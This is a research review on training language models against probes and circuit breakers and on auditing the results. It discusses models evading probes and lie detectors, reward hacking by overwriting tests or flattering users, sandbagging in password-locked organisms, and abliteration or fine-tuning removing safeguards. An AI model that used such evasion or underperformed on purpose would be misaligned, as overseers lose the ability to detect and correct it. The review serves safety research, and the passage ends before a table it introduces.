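The probe loss doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, and this affected how the models answered harmful requests. Under updated probes, at most 1% of these answers were explicit refusals at the training steps chosen for the comparison. The abliterated Llama-3's answer to a request for a bomb-making tutorial described a "bomb" as a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and a large share were disrupted text, particularly on Mistral. The paper compares this disrupted text to the breakdown that circuit breakers cause.

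The models rarely refused harmless requests either, rejecting at most 6% of those in XSTest. This is weak evidence against overcaution, because a model that hardly ever refuses openly will do well on any test that counts refusals of harmless requests.

The honesty results look better. The benchmark, MASK, compares a model's answers when asked plainly what it believes with its answers under pressure to say something else, and counts contradictions as dishonest. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. The answers stayed coherent. For example, when told to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented evidence, while a probe-trained version challenged the premise. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best training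 step by its score on the same 100 prompts.

The Llama-3 version with 16 updated probes scored 0.07 against both GCG and prefilled replies, while the ordinary Llama-3 scored 0.10 against GCG and 0.59 against prefilled replies. None of these attacks was adapted to the defense, and the paper acknowledges that resisting them can't show that a model is secure.

Abliteration changed the harmfulness scores of the models with updated probes by −0.03 to +0.07, while it raised the ordinary Llama-3's score from 0.09 to 0.76. Abliteration has little to remove from models that rarely refuse. But it raised the scores of three of the four models trained with a new probe at each step by 0.18 to 0.22, so the resistance depends on details of the training.

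Fine-tuning is a much bigger problem. After training on 400 harmless conversations, the Llama-3 version with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama-3 rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. A customer who adapted such a model to a new task could undo its safety training without meaning to. The paper suggests, but does not test, that probe training makes only a small adjustment to an abliterated model, and that further training easily overrides this adjustment.

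### Could a new probe still find the concept?

The researchers then fitted linear probes from scratch to the finished models and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. For harmfulness, AUROC was 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models and 0.85 to 0.90 in the models trained against updated probes. For dishonesty, it was 0.99 before training and 0.98 to 0.99 afterwards, so the models had not merged the two groups.

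Refit probes had almost the same AUROC, from 0.85 to 0.90, on the models that evaded their frozen probes. A high AUROC from a refit probe therefore doesn't show that training improved the model's behavior. The result also shows that this kind of evasion defeats only the old probe, and that an auditor with labeled examples can fit a new one.

AUROC can also overstate how well an old probe still works. It depends only on the order of the scores, so if training lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but the probe can stop flagging inputs at its original threshold. An auditor who keeps an old probe therefore has to check the threshold as well.

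These detection results come mainly from held-out examples from the data sets used to train the probes. On other data sets, probes still separated harmful from harmless examples well, with AUROCs of at least 0.91. But on MASK, the benchmark that shows the improvement in honesty, the dishonesty probe was not a good lie detector even on the original model, where its AUROC was 0.73. After training, its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.72.

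It is also unclear what the refit harmfulness probes respond to. When one scored a trained model's harmless dessert recipe, it scored the word "bomb" highest. The paper takes this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. But a probe that responds to alarming subjects may be much less useful for detecting harmful behavior, especially in a model that often gives harmless answers to alarming requests.

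### Evading a detector through wording

A model can lower a probe's score by moving its activations or by writing bad answers that the probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, isolated the second possibility by having their lie detector always read the original model's activations, which training could not change.

They built a data set of 65,000 questions, each with some background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks whether an app's recommendations have had any problems, and the deceptive answer conceals a known incident. The lie detector, fitted on 5% of the data, then helped label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. This scoring imitates inexpensive human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it.

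If the detector catches a share p of all lies, a typical lie is worth

−p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

which beats the truth only when p is below one third. At p = 0.7, a typical lie is worth −0.1. Yet when Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model tries several answers to each prompt and learns from the ones with the highest rewards, it lied more than 85% of the time once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. These can't have been typical lies. The model had found the ones that the detector misses.

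Three changes prevented this. The first was a detector that caught more lies. When it caught 95% of them, only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. The second was a strong KL penalty for departing from the starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, this penalty brought lying down toward zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The third was DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers and doesn't let the model try out its own. It kept deception below 25% at realistic detector accuracies.

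The deceptive models' lies were still partly detectable. One model lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of those lies scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more lies but also caused more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave used a single dataset and started from models that were already fairly honest. They expect lie detectors to be more accurate on larger models, but they also expect those models to need fewer examples to discover what a detector misses. They doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for frontier models, since developers now train reasoning models with weaker ones.

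### When a reward favors the bad behavior

Training against a probe gets harder when the task rewards the unwanted behavior. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the task as intended. Its three environments for Qwen3-4B include a coding task in which the model can overwrite the tests and a medical chat in which it can flatter the user. In most runs with simple probe penalties, the model still hacked the reward and did worse at the task than a model that didn't hack.

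The experiment separated the two kinds of evasion by scoring each answer twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's activations on the same text. Suppose a hack scores 3 at the start of training, and a later one scores −2 on the trained model but 1 on the original. The score dropped by 5 in total. The change in text accounts for 2 of that, because the score on the original model fell from 3 to 1, and the change in the trained model's activations accounts for the other 3.

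The models first learned to evade the probe by changing their text, and changed their activations only after reward hacking had become their dominant behavior. They did this even though the penalty only lowered their reward and provided no gradient showing which way to move the activations. The paper concludes that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to shift its representations, and disagrees on this with *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of deception probes in reinforcement learning.

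*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with a similar penalty. In a number puzzle, the model could get full reward by reading a forbidden file or by learning a legitimate pattern in the answers. With a penalty along a probe's direction, the model read the file at most 0.4% of the time, and the good behavior carried over to chess puzzles. The model solved 48–60% of problems honestly when the direction came from the model being trained, and 71% when the direction came from a frozen copy of the original model.

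The two results may differ because the puzzle offered an honest way to earn the same reward, which left the model with less to gain from evasion. No experiment has yet varied this factor alone, so other differences between the tasks could also be the cause.

### Keeping the probe out of the model's reach

A developer can fit the probe to a frozen model and run the trained model's text through it, so that the trained model can't benefit from shifting its own activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. When a monitoring probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then graded the retractions and corrections using the frozen original model's activations, and reinforcement learning rewarded the good ones.

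The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the model making fewer of them in the first place. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model made about as many claims as before, so it had not just become vaguer. Probes appeal to developers partly because they cost less. Grading the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large language model with web search.

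The grading probes chose good corrections about equally well from the trained model's activations and the original's, which suggests that training preserved the signal they rely on. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier than evading the probe, but acknowledge that more training could change this. A frozen reader also can't prevent the kind of evasion that Cundy and Gleave found, because a model can still learn to produce wording that the reader misjudges.

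Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared a frozen reader with a direct penalty on a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training. In the first experiment, the original model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, a probe picked the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, or to 11% when a text classifier picked the replies instead. A probe refit after training had an AUROC of 0.93 when the probe had picked the replies and 0.77 when the classifier had. Training on text alone can evidently also make toxicity harder to detect with a probe, and in this test it did so more than training with the probe's choices.

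In the other experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's score to the loss. Afterward, 35 of 100 test replies were toxic with the penalty and 38 without it. The training probe's AUROC was 0.94 with the penalty and 0.97 without it, while refit probes had 0.97 and 0.96. They suspect that the penalty lowered all the scores but mostly kept their order, much like the shift that defeated the frozen probes in the larger models. They ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy.

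### Which conditions lead to better behavior?

Refitting a probe matters when it reads the model being trained, because training can make the probe out of date. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, refitting made more difference than the number or type of probes. A probe that reads a frozen copy of the model doesn't have this problem, so the main danger is the probe's own mistakes.

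Detector quality therefore matters most when the model can search for the detector's mistakes. Once the detector missed more than about 30% of lies, models trained with GRPO learned to lie most of the time, while models trained with DPO were less able to exploit the misses. Some detector designs may be harder to evade. Wehner and Fritz report that Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models learned to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, but not probes that use attention or take the highest score across all tokens.

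Training on-policy, on text the model writes itself, lets the model find answers that fool a fixed detector, as Cundy and Gleave found. When the probe is updated, the model can also lower its loss by writing a better answer, which it could not do if the developer supplied the text.

Regularization penalizes a model for moving away from a reference, so how well it works depends on the reference. For Cundy and Gleave, the reference was a fairly honest model, so the KL penalty favored honesty. In the harmfulness experiments, the reference was a model that complied with harmful requests, and the penalty covered only ordinary conversations. It preserved the model's abilities in those conversations but did nothing to stop the model from evading frozen probes.

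### What carries over to circuit breakers?

Rerouting compares every activation with a frozen reference model, so its implicit detectors never update, much like the probes in the frozen-probe runs. Those runs weaken one argument for rerouting, which is that not rewarding harmful behavior is enough to ensure it disappears. Nothing in their loss rewarded harmful answers, but the models kept giving them.

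But the models evaded the frozen probes by shifting harmful and harmless activations together. The KL term constrained only the predictions on harmless text, so the activations could move and the later layers could adjust to the shift. The same adjustment probably let the models keep producing harmful answers too. Rerouting's retain loss prevents this by penalizing changes to the harmless activations themselves. In the example, moving everything three units to the left would leave a rerouting loss of 0.82 on the harmful text and add a retain loss of 3 on the harmless text.

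Rerouting requires the harmful activations themselves to change, which would explain why models with circuit breakers tend to produce gibberish, while the models trained against frozen probes kept complying. This explanation is an inference from the two losses, since none of these experiments trained circuit breakers and probe penalties side by side.

The advantage of updated probes applies less well to rerouting. Updated probes respond to what the model currently writes, while rerouting trains on a fixed set of harmful answers and stops once the activations for those answers are at right angles to the original ones. The version of circuit breakers that Simko and colleagues trained with an attack network is the closest to an updated probe, because the network keeps searching for new activations that lead to harmful answers.

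In reinforcement learning, a large gap between the trained and original models' probe scores on the same text was a warning sign that representations had shifted. Auditors also can't use this test on circuit breakers, which are supposed to create such a gap on harmful text. A large gap could mean either that the defense works or that the model is evading the probe. Auditors would have to check whether the model can still complete a harmful answer after its activations have moved.

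## What changes inside the trained model, and can auditors still read it?

Almost any training changes a model's activations, and many of these changes don't interfere with an audit. Auditors need to know whether the available tools still give correct readings on the trained model.

### Three kinds of damage

A tool is stale when it gives wrong readings on the trained model but a new version fitted to that model would work, as happened with the frozen probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Information is lost when no simple tool can recover the property from the activations, even if it is newly fitted. False reassurance occurs when a tool does well on its test data but still classifies harmful behavior as harmless. This is the most dangerous kind of damage because auditors see no failure that would prompt them to look elsewhere.

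| Damage | What to measure | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale tool | The old tool at its old threshold, and a refit tool, on the same texts | The old tool fails and the refit tool works |
| Lost information | Refit tools of several types, at every layer, on the original and trained models | All of them do worse on the trained model |
| False reassurance | A refit tool on harmful answers that the trained model really gives | The tool is accurate on its test set but scores these answers as harmless |

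Before attributing any of these problems to the training, an auditor also has to run the test on the original model, because the tool may not have worked there either.

*RefusalGuard* makes a similar distinction for refusal. Its anchored analysis tracks how a fine-tuned model's activations move relative to the original model's refusal directions, and its comparative analysis estimates those directions again after fine-tuning. The first can reveal that a tool is stale, and the second can help reveal lost information. Neither can reveal false reassurance, which auditors can find only by comparing the tool's readings with the model's behavior.

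### What rerouting does to activations

Zou and colleagues gave the original model and the one trained with circuit breakers the same opening of a harmful answer, such as the first words of bomb-making instructions, and compared their activations token by token. The activations hardly differed at layer 5, which makes sense because the rerouting loss applies only at layers 10 and 20. From layer 10 onward, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations changed sharply partway through the opening, before the trained model had generated any text of its own.

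The activations often became much longer too, although the rerouting loss does not depend on length. The increase varied by layer and prompt. For the bomb-making opening, length hardly grew at layer 10 but rose clearly at layer 20. In another test, when the researchers disguised the name of a drug in the opening, Mistral's circuit breakers tripped only after the model had begun to write. The cosines then fell only slightly, while the length of the activations in later layers rose sharply.

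Zou and colleagues propose using these changes to trigger an alarm. Measuring the cosine means running the original model alongside the trained one, which roughly doubles the computation. Measuring length requires only the trained model but can miss some cases. In the earlier example, an alarm set to go off above a length of 8 would detect an activation that moved from (4, 3) to (−6, 8) but miss one that moved to (−3, 4), which satisfies the rerouting loss equally well. A probe fitted to examples of tripped circuit breakers could use both length and direction.

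The evidence for the alarm consists of plots for a few openings, with no averages and no false-alarm rate. A more basic limit is that the alarm only detects a tripped circuit breaker. A successful attack usually doesn't trip the breaker, so the alarm would probably miss the replies that an auditor most needs to see.

### Does a new probe work on a circuit-breaker model?

Bullwinkel and colleagues come closest to testing new probes before and after circuit-breaker training. On held-out text from the circuit breakers' own training sets, the probes they fitted to study Crescendo were 99.7% accurate for the original Llama-3 and 99.9% accurate for the circuit-breaker version. When they plotted the two directions along which the activations varied most, harmful and harmless texts separated clearly in the circuit-breaker model and only slightly in the original. So rerouting didn't erase the difference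 between harmful and harmless text, at least for text like its training data.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The probes read the last layer of the original model but layer 20 of the circuit-breaker model. The plotted directions covered only 6.7% of the variation in the original model's activations, so the plot is weak evidence of what a probe could find there. The researchers also appear to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same answer in both the training and test sets and make the probes look more accurate than they are.

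In successful Crescendo conversations, the same probes' readings made harmful answers look mostly harmless, which would falsely reassure an auditor. This happened on both models, with and without circuit breakers, so rerouting can't be the cause. Rerouting might still make the problem worse, but five conversations are too few to tell.

### Refusal after latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (April 2025) compares three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings, and one trained with LAT at layer 4. The researchers computed the difference in activations within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of these differences, then the next largest, and so on.

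Suppose three such differences are (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their squared lengths are 9, 10 and 10, which add up to 29. The first coordinate accounts for 27 of the 29, or 93%, so a single direction describes these differences well.

The researchers also removed each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. All figures are percentages.

| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | Share of first direction | Share of second direction | Still refused after removal |
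|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4 | 4.8 | 20.4 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 43.8 | 4.8 | 38.1 |
| LAT | 54 | 20 | 16.9 |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) concentrated more of the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts in two directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal out. In all three models, removing the refusal direction computed from the LAT model left fewer refusals than removing one computed from either of the other versions.

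These results are mostly good news for auditors. After latent adversarial training (LAT), a couple of directions describe the difference between harmful and harmless requests better than before. Layer 14 was the best place to remove refusal in all three versions of the model, so an auditor wouldn't have to search for a new layer. The original model's refusal direction was somewhat less effective on the LAT model, so an auditor who reused it would be working with a slightly outdated tool, although the paper describes LAT's gain in robustness as marginal.

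The paper also concludes that LAT made the model more vulnerable to having its own refusal direction removed. This holds when LAT is compared with the version with perturbed embeddings, but the confidence intervals for LAT and the original model overlap. All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023.

However, in plots of the two directions with the most overall variation, harmful and harmless activations looked less separate after LAT. This doesn't contradict the SVD results, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that distinguish the two groups. The researchers didn't fit probes, so it's unclear whether harmful requests are harder to detect after LAT.

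### When the control of refusal moves

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, tracked refusal during training. They trained Mistral-7B with R2D2, which uses adversarial prompts instead of perturbed activations, and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning. At several points, they searched for the direction that best controlled refusal while keeping changes to the model's predictions on harmless prompts within a set limit.

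The table shows where they found it in the R2D2 model, along with the percentage of GCG attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused. The researchers used the same fixed attacks at every step but generated new adaptive attacks for each version of the model.

| Training step | Layer of best direction | Fixed GCG | Adaptive GCG | Harmless requests refused |
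|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 100 | 24 | 0.0 | Not tested | 100.0 |
| 250 | 0 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 66.4 |
| 500 | 0 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 22.8 |

Early in training, the model resisted every attack, but at step 50 it helpfully answered none of 60 ordinary requests. As its helpfulness recovered, the attacks began to work again, and the best direction for controlling refusal moved from a late layer to the first one.

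Lan and colleagues note that directions in late layers can still separate harmful from harmless prompts after this move, though they are less usable for controlling refusal. An auditor with a probe at layer 23 might see steady accuracy and wrongly assume that the same mechanism still governs refusal. The auditor would have to intervene on the direction and observe the model's behavior to notice the change.

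Even an intervention can mislead an auditor. Removing a refusal direction normally makes a model comply, but at step 500, removing the three main directions at the selected layer, computed in the usual way as differences in means, made the model refuse more. The fixed attacks' success rate fell from 25% to zero, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.8% to 96.8%. An auditor who tried this edit might conclude that the model's refusals were very robust, although adaptive GCG broke the unedited model 61.3% of the time. The comparison with abliteration is loose, because the researchers edited only one layer, while abliteration removes a direction from every layer.

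At step 50, the same kind of edit eliminated refusals of harmless requests, but every reply was empty or nonsensical. An auditor who only counted refusals would have mistaken these replies for compliance.

In this experiment, a large turn in the refusal directions would have failed as a warning sign. By step 500 the directions had turned by up to 42.6° under R2D2 and 53.3° under ordinary fine-tuning, yet the fixed attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time against the R2D2 model and 57.8% of the time against the ordinarily fine-tuned model. The effective number of directions was no more helpful, since it stayed at about 1.2 throughout.

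Lan and colleagues trained one model once with each method, so the move to the first layer may not be typical. The LAT experiment on Llama-2 showed no comparable move.

### Can training remove the information?

The best evidence that training on activations can cause real information loss comes from RepNoise, a related defense described in *Representation Noising* (2024). RepNoise makes models harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes by pushing their activations on harmful text toward random noise. The researchers fitted new linear probes at each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, using 15,000 examples from BeaverTails, half of them unsafe. The probes were significantly less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original. A defense that penalized only harmful output didn't have this effect. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on harmful data afterward did not restore the probes' accuracy.

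The drop in probe accuracy was consistent across ten repetitions but not necessarily large. It came from an early version of RepNoise with one loss weight set to 4. With that weight at 0.001, accuracy fell only slightly. The probes were linear and used activations averaged over the whole text, so a nonlinear probe or one that used single tokens might have recovered more information. Fine-tuning with more data and a higher learning rate could still defeat RepNoise and restore the behavior.

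It is uncertain how far this applies to circuit breakers, because a model can satisfy the rerouting loss without losing any information. RMU is more likely to have the same effect as RepNoise, because it pushes the representations of all hazardous text toward a single target.

### Comparing the trained model with the original

An auditor who has both the original and the trained model can look for the changes directly, without a probe for any particular concept. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original model's weights from the trained model's and apply SVD to the difference. They keep the top 20 directions from each matrix that writes to the residual stream. As the model runs, their tool measures each activation's cosine similarity to these directions and flags any value outside the range seen on ordinary text.

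This tool should work well on rerouting, because rerouting changes activations on harmful text a lot. In the running example, training moved the harmful text's activation from (4, 3) to (−6, 8), a change of (−10, 5). Scaled to length 1, that is (−0.89, 0.45). If the tool recovers this direction from the weights, the new harmful activation has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it, compared with 0.22 for the harmless text at (1, 4). The auditor can see this difference without labeled examples of harm.

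Zhong and Raghunathan tested the tool on three models: one with circuit breakers, one with RMU, and one trained to forget Harry Potter. It detected between 36.2% and 95.4% of the requests involving the suppressed material, with a median of 91.0%. This is one of the few direct tests of an interpretability tool on a circuit-breaker model, and it shows that training on activations leaves changes that auditors can detect. But the tool detects whatever the training changed, not harmful behavior itself, so it may also miss a harmful conversation that doesn't trigger the circuit breakers.

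Other traces show only that the training took place. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that small classifiers could identify from activations whether output came from an original model or its RMU version. They were right at least 98.4% of the time on all four models tested, even though half the test prompts were unrelated to the hazardous subjects. Classifiers given only the text did much worse on some models. On general knowledge questions, they were right 54% of the time for Zephyr-7B, close to guessing, and 96% for Yi-34B.

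Classifiers trained on one model didn't always work on another. The one trained on Zephyr-7B was about 99% accurate on Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B, but 75% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B. The one trained on Llama-3.1-8B was close to chance on Qwen and Yi. So an outside auditor without the original model couldn't count on a classifier trained on a different one. Even an auditor who knows that a developer used RMU can't tell from that what knowledge remains in the model.

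### Would traces of narrow fine-tuning appear here?

Training on a narrow subject can leave much more informative traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (first released in October 2025) compares models' activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts before and after fine-tuning. The researchers averaged the differences at the middle layer and translated the averages into related words. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these methods produced cooking terms and recipes, although the web texts were unrelated to baking.

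The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. The agent could ask the models up to five questions, and it identified the general subject for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The paper attributes the traces to overfitting. The training examples all share a theme, so the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agents generally failed. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

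The paper didn't test circuit breakers or LAT, but its explanation suggests their traces on random web text would be weak. Rerouting's retain loss should suppress a constant theme more strongly than mixing in unrelated text does, and LAT usually includes ordinary conversations in its training data. The RMU results are weak evidence against this prediction, because RMU also has a retain loss and classifiers still recognized it on unrelated prompts. But a pattern a trained classifier can detect may not translate into meaningful words.

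Auditors might learn more by comparing the models' activations on harmful text, where rerouting forces a large change. But if the model also has a hidden flaw from earlier training, that change might obscure the flaw's trace. The retain loss should leave the trace mostly intact on ordinary text, so it may be worth comparing the models on both kinds of text.

### The missing experiment

Sparse autoencoders, like probes, can become unreliable after rerouting, because a feature that used to respond to harmful text may not respond to the moved activations. An auditor could detect this by checking how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations on harmful text. The average error on ordinary text would probably stay low, because the retain loss keeps those activations close to their original values.

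No published study appears to have tested sparse autoencoders or activation differences on random text before and after a model was trained with circuit breakers, LAT or refusal-direction hardening. The direct evidence on these models comes mostly from probes, the removal of refusal directions and the weight-based tool, each applied to one or a few models.

A proper test would start with a model organism that has a known flaw, such as lying about a particular subject. Researchers would leave one copy unchanged, train several others with a different defense each, and give another ordinary refusal training on similar data for the same number of steps. Any training can make auditing tools built for the original model less reliable, so the copy with ordinary refusal training would help show whether training on activations makes them worse still.

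The researchers would fit probes and sparse autoencoders to the model before training, then run both these original tools and refit versions on every copy. The test texts should include harmful answers that each copy wrote under attack, because false reassurance from the tools may not show up on text the researchers supply. Auditors who don't know the flaw would then try to find it in each copy. If they succeeded less often with the circuit-breaker copy than with the copy given ordinary refusal training, and the flaw was still present in both, that would be direct evidence that circuit-breaker training harms audits. Training the copies would take little effort, so most of the work would be in the attacks and the blind audits.

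## Can auditors still draw out abilities that a circuit breaker suppresses?

Auditors look for dangerous abilities as well as hidden flaws. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and chooses safeguards partly on the results. If the model can do more than it shows in these tests, the safeguards may be too weak. Evaluators therefore rely on elicitation, which means trying to make a model show abilities it doesn't otherwise display.

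### Hidden abilities and sandbagging

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers a representative set of questions well. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it answer them well. A prompt that asks for a professional translation from French is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability being tested. By this definition, an evaluator can show that a model has an ability but can hardly ever show that it lacks one, since a better prompt may exist.

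Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose. A model might sandbag to serve its own goals, or a dishonest developer might train it to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) add in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers could also cause it by mistake, for example through shallow unlearning that hides a dangerous ability without removing it. A circuit breaker could have the same effect. If a model outputs gibberish whenever a test question is about dangerous viruses, its score will be low whether or not it still has the knowledge.

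### Password-locked models

To test how well elicitation works, researchers need models known to have a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues made them by training a model on two versions of each prompt, one with a password and one without. The training answers came from a strong model when the prompt contained the password and from a much weaker model when it didn't. The trained model performs well only with the password, so researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there, then try to bring it out without the password.

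A common score is the share of the performance gap that a method closes:

recovery = (elicited accuracy − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy)

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with the password and 20% without it. A method that raises the locked model's score to 55% regains 35 of the 70 lost percentage points, a recovery of 50%. Recovery is negative if the method lowers the locked model's score below 20%.

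Fine-tuning usually unlocks ordinary password-locked models easily. In tests by Greenblatt and colleagues, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. The multiple-choice questions in MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because the model learns less from a single letter than from a full answer. Training on one kind of problem also restored ability on other kinds, even those locked with a different password.

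Taylor and colleagues tested elicitation in a game between two teams. One team fine-tuned five versions of Llama-3.3-70B, some of which sandbagged, and the other had to identify the sandbaggers. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagger's full performance. It also sometimes improved the honest models, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The second team classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models had not been sandbagging, didn't help. Auditors therefore can't count on the effect Greenblatt and colleagues saw, in which training on one task restored performance on others.

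### Rerouting whenever the password is absent

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced an organism meant to be harder to unlock, by adding circuit breakers to a password lock. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, describe how they built their own version:

1. Train an ordinary password lock and merge it into the model's weights.
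2. Train a second adapter for 300 steps. The rerouting loss applies to prompts without the password, and the retain loss to prompts with it.

The rerouting covers every layer from 30% to 80% of the way through the model. Its strength has to be tuned carefully, because too much damages the model's answers when the password is given and too little fails to disrupt the locked state. The rerouting weight that worked ranged from 0.5 on Mistral-7B to 4 on Qwen2.5-7B.

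This isn't how developers use circuit breakers for safety, because these trip even on a school science question if the password is missing.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues tested whether prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities in model organisms with and without circuit breakers. According to a summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could, but steering, which adds a vector to the activations, could not. Only fine-tuning worked when the task was to write code, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it. They also released their organisms, which later researchers used to test new methods.

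### Setting an activation to its honest value

Le and colleagues suspected that steering had failed because it used the wrong operation. Their method, reference-grafting, replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v + t·v

Here v is the unit vector pointing from the average locked activation to the average honest one, and t is the average honest value along v. The formula sets the value along v to t, whatever it was before. Abliteration is the special case where t is zero.

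On one locked Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value along v was about −28 when the model sandbagged and 68 when it answered honestly. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero doesn't reach that threshold, and across four versions of this model, doing so recovered only 34% of the gap on average, while grafting recovered 98%. On each of 11 models with ordinary locks, grafting at up to five well-chosen layers recovered an average of 94% to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning.

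Le and colleagues then added rerouting to the lock and trained four versions with different random seeds. Grafting's recovery fell from 99% on the ordinary lock to −11%, and fine-tuning and the other methods recovered at most 19%. The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within 4 percentage points of the base model's, and removing the rerouting adapter brought back the ordinary lock.

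More complicated edits did no better. One reproduced the unlocked activations quite closely, with almost no error along v, but still recovered 2% or less. Le and colleagues conclude that the later layers reroute the activations again after each edit, so no fixed correction lasts.

The 99% figure overstates how easy ordinary locks would be to audit. The researchers computed v and t from activations recorded with the password, which a real auditor wouldn't have. When they estimated the direction without the password or any labels from the test task, recovery on an ordinary lock fell to about 28%.

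### Why one edit is not enough

Tan and colleagues explain the failure with a causal model of how a locked model reaches its answer. Early layers write the intention to sandbag into the residual stream along v, and a later layer reads it and determines the answer. Suppose the last write is at layer 15 and the read is at layer 22. Changing the value along v at layer 12 would fail because later layers write it again, and changing it at layer 25 would be too late to affect the answer. The change should work only from layer 15 to layer 22.

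They tested this on locks made by prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A graft at a single layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in none of the 15 circuit-broken runs, compared with 28 of the 33 runs with the other three kinds of lock. The median recovery in the circuit-broken runs was between 1% and 5%, depending on the model. Rerouting trains every layer in the middle of the network to rewrite the whole activation, so there is no layer where the rewriting is complete but the answer is not yet determined.

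Their second method, context grafting, did work. Attention lets each token use stored vectors, called keys and values, from earlier tokens. The researchers ran the password through the model once, saved its keys and values, and inserted them while the model answered questions without the password. Recovery was 100% on both the ordinary and the circuit-broken locks.

Tan and colleagues also prove that inserting these vectors gives the same answers as typing the password, so this is less of a breakthrough than it sounds. More interestingly, vectors from a wrong password with the same format worked just as well. Since the proof applies to any string, typing that wrong password should have unlocked the models too. These models apparently respond to anything that looks enough like the password. This is a weakness in how these models were locked, and it doesn't give auditors a general way past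 rerouting.

### The attention-head study

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested the organisms that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention step. They measured how closely the outputs of different heads varied together and found that, when models sandbagged, heads became less connected to others in their group. They then trained small adjustments to the heads that had lost the most connections. They found these heads without the password, by comparing the locked model's normal state with its state after a prefilled opening that committed it to answering correctly.

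The table gives accuracy in percent for two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. Guessing would give about 25%.

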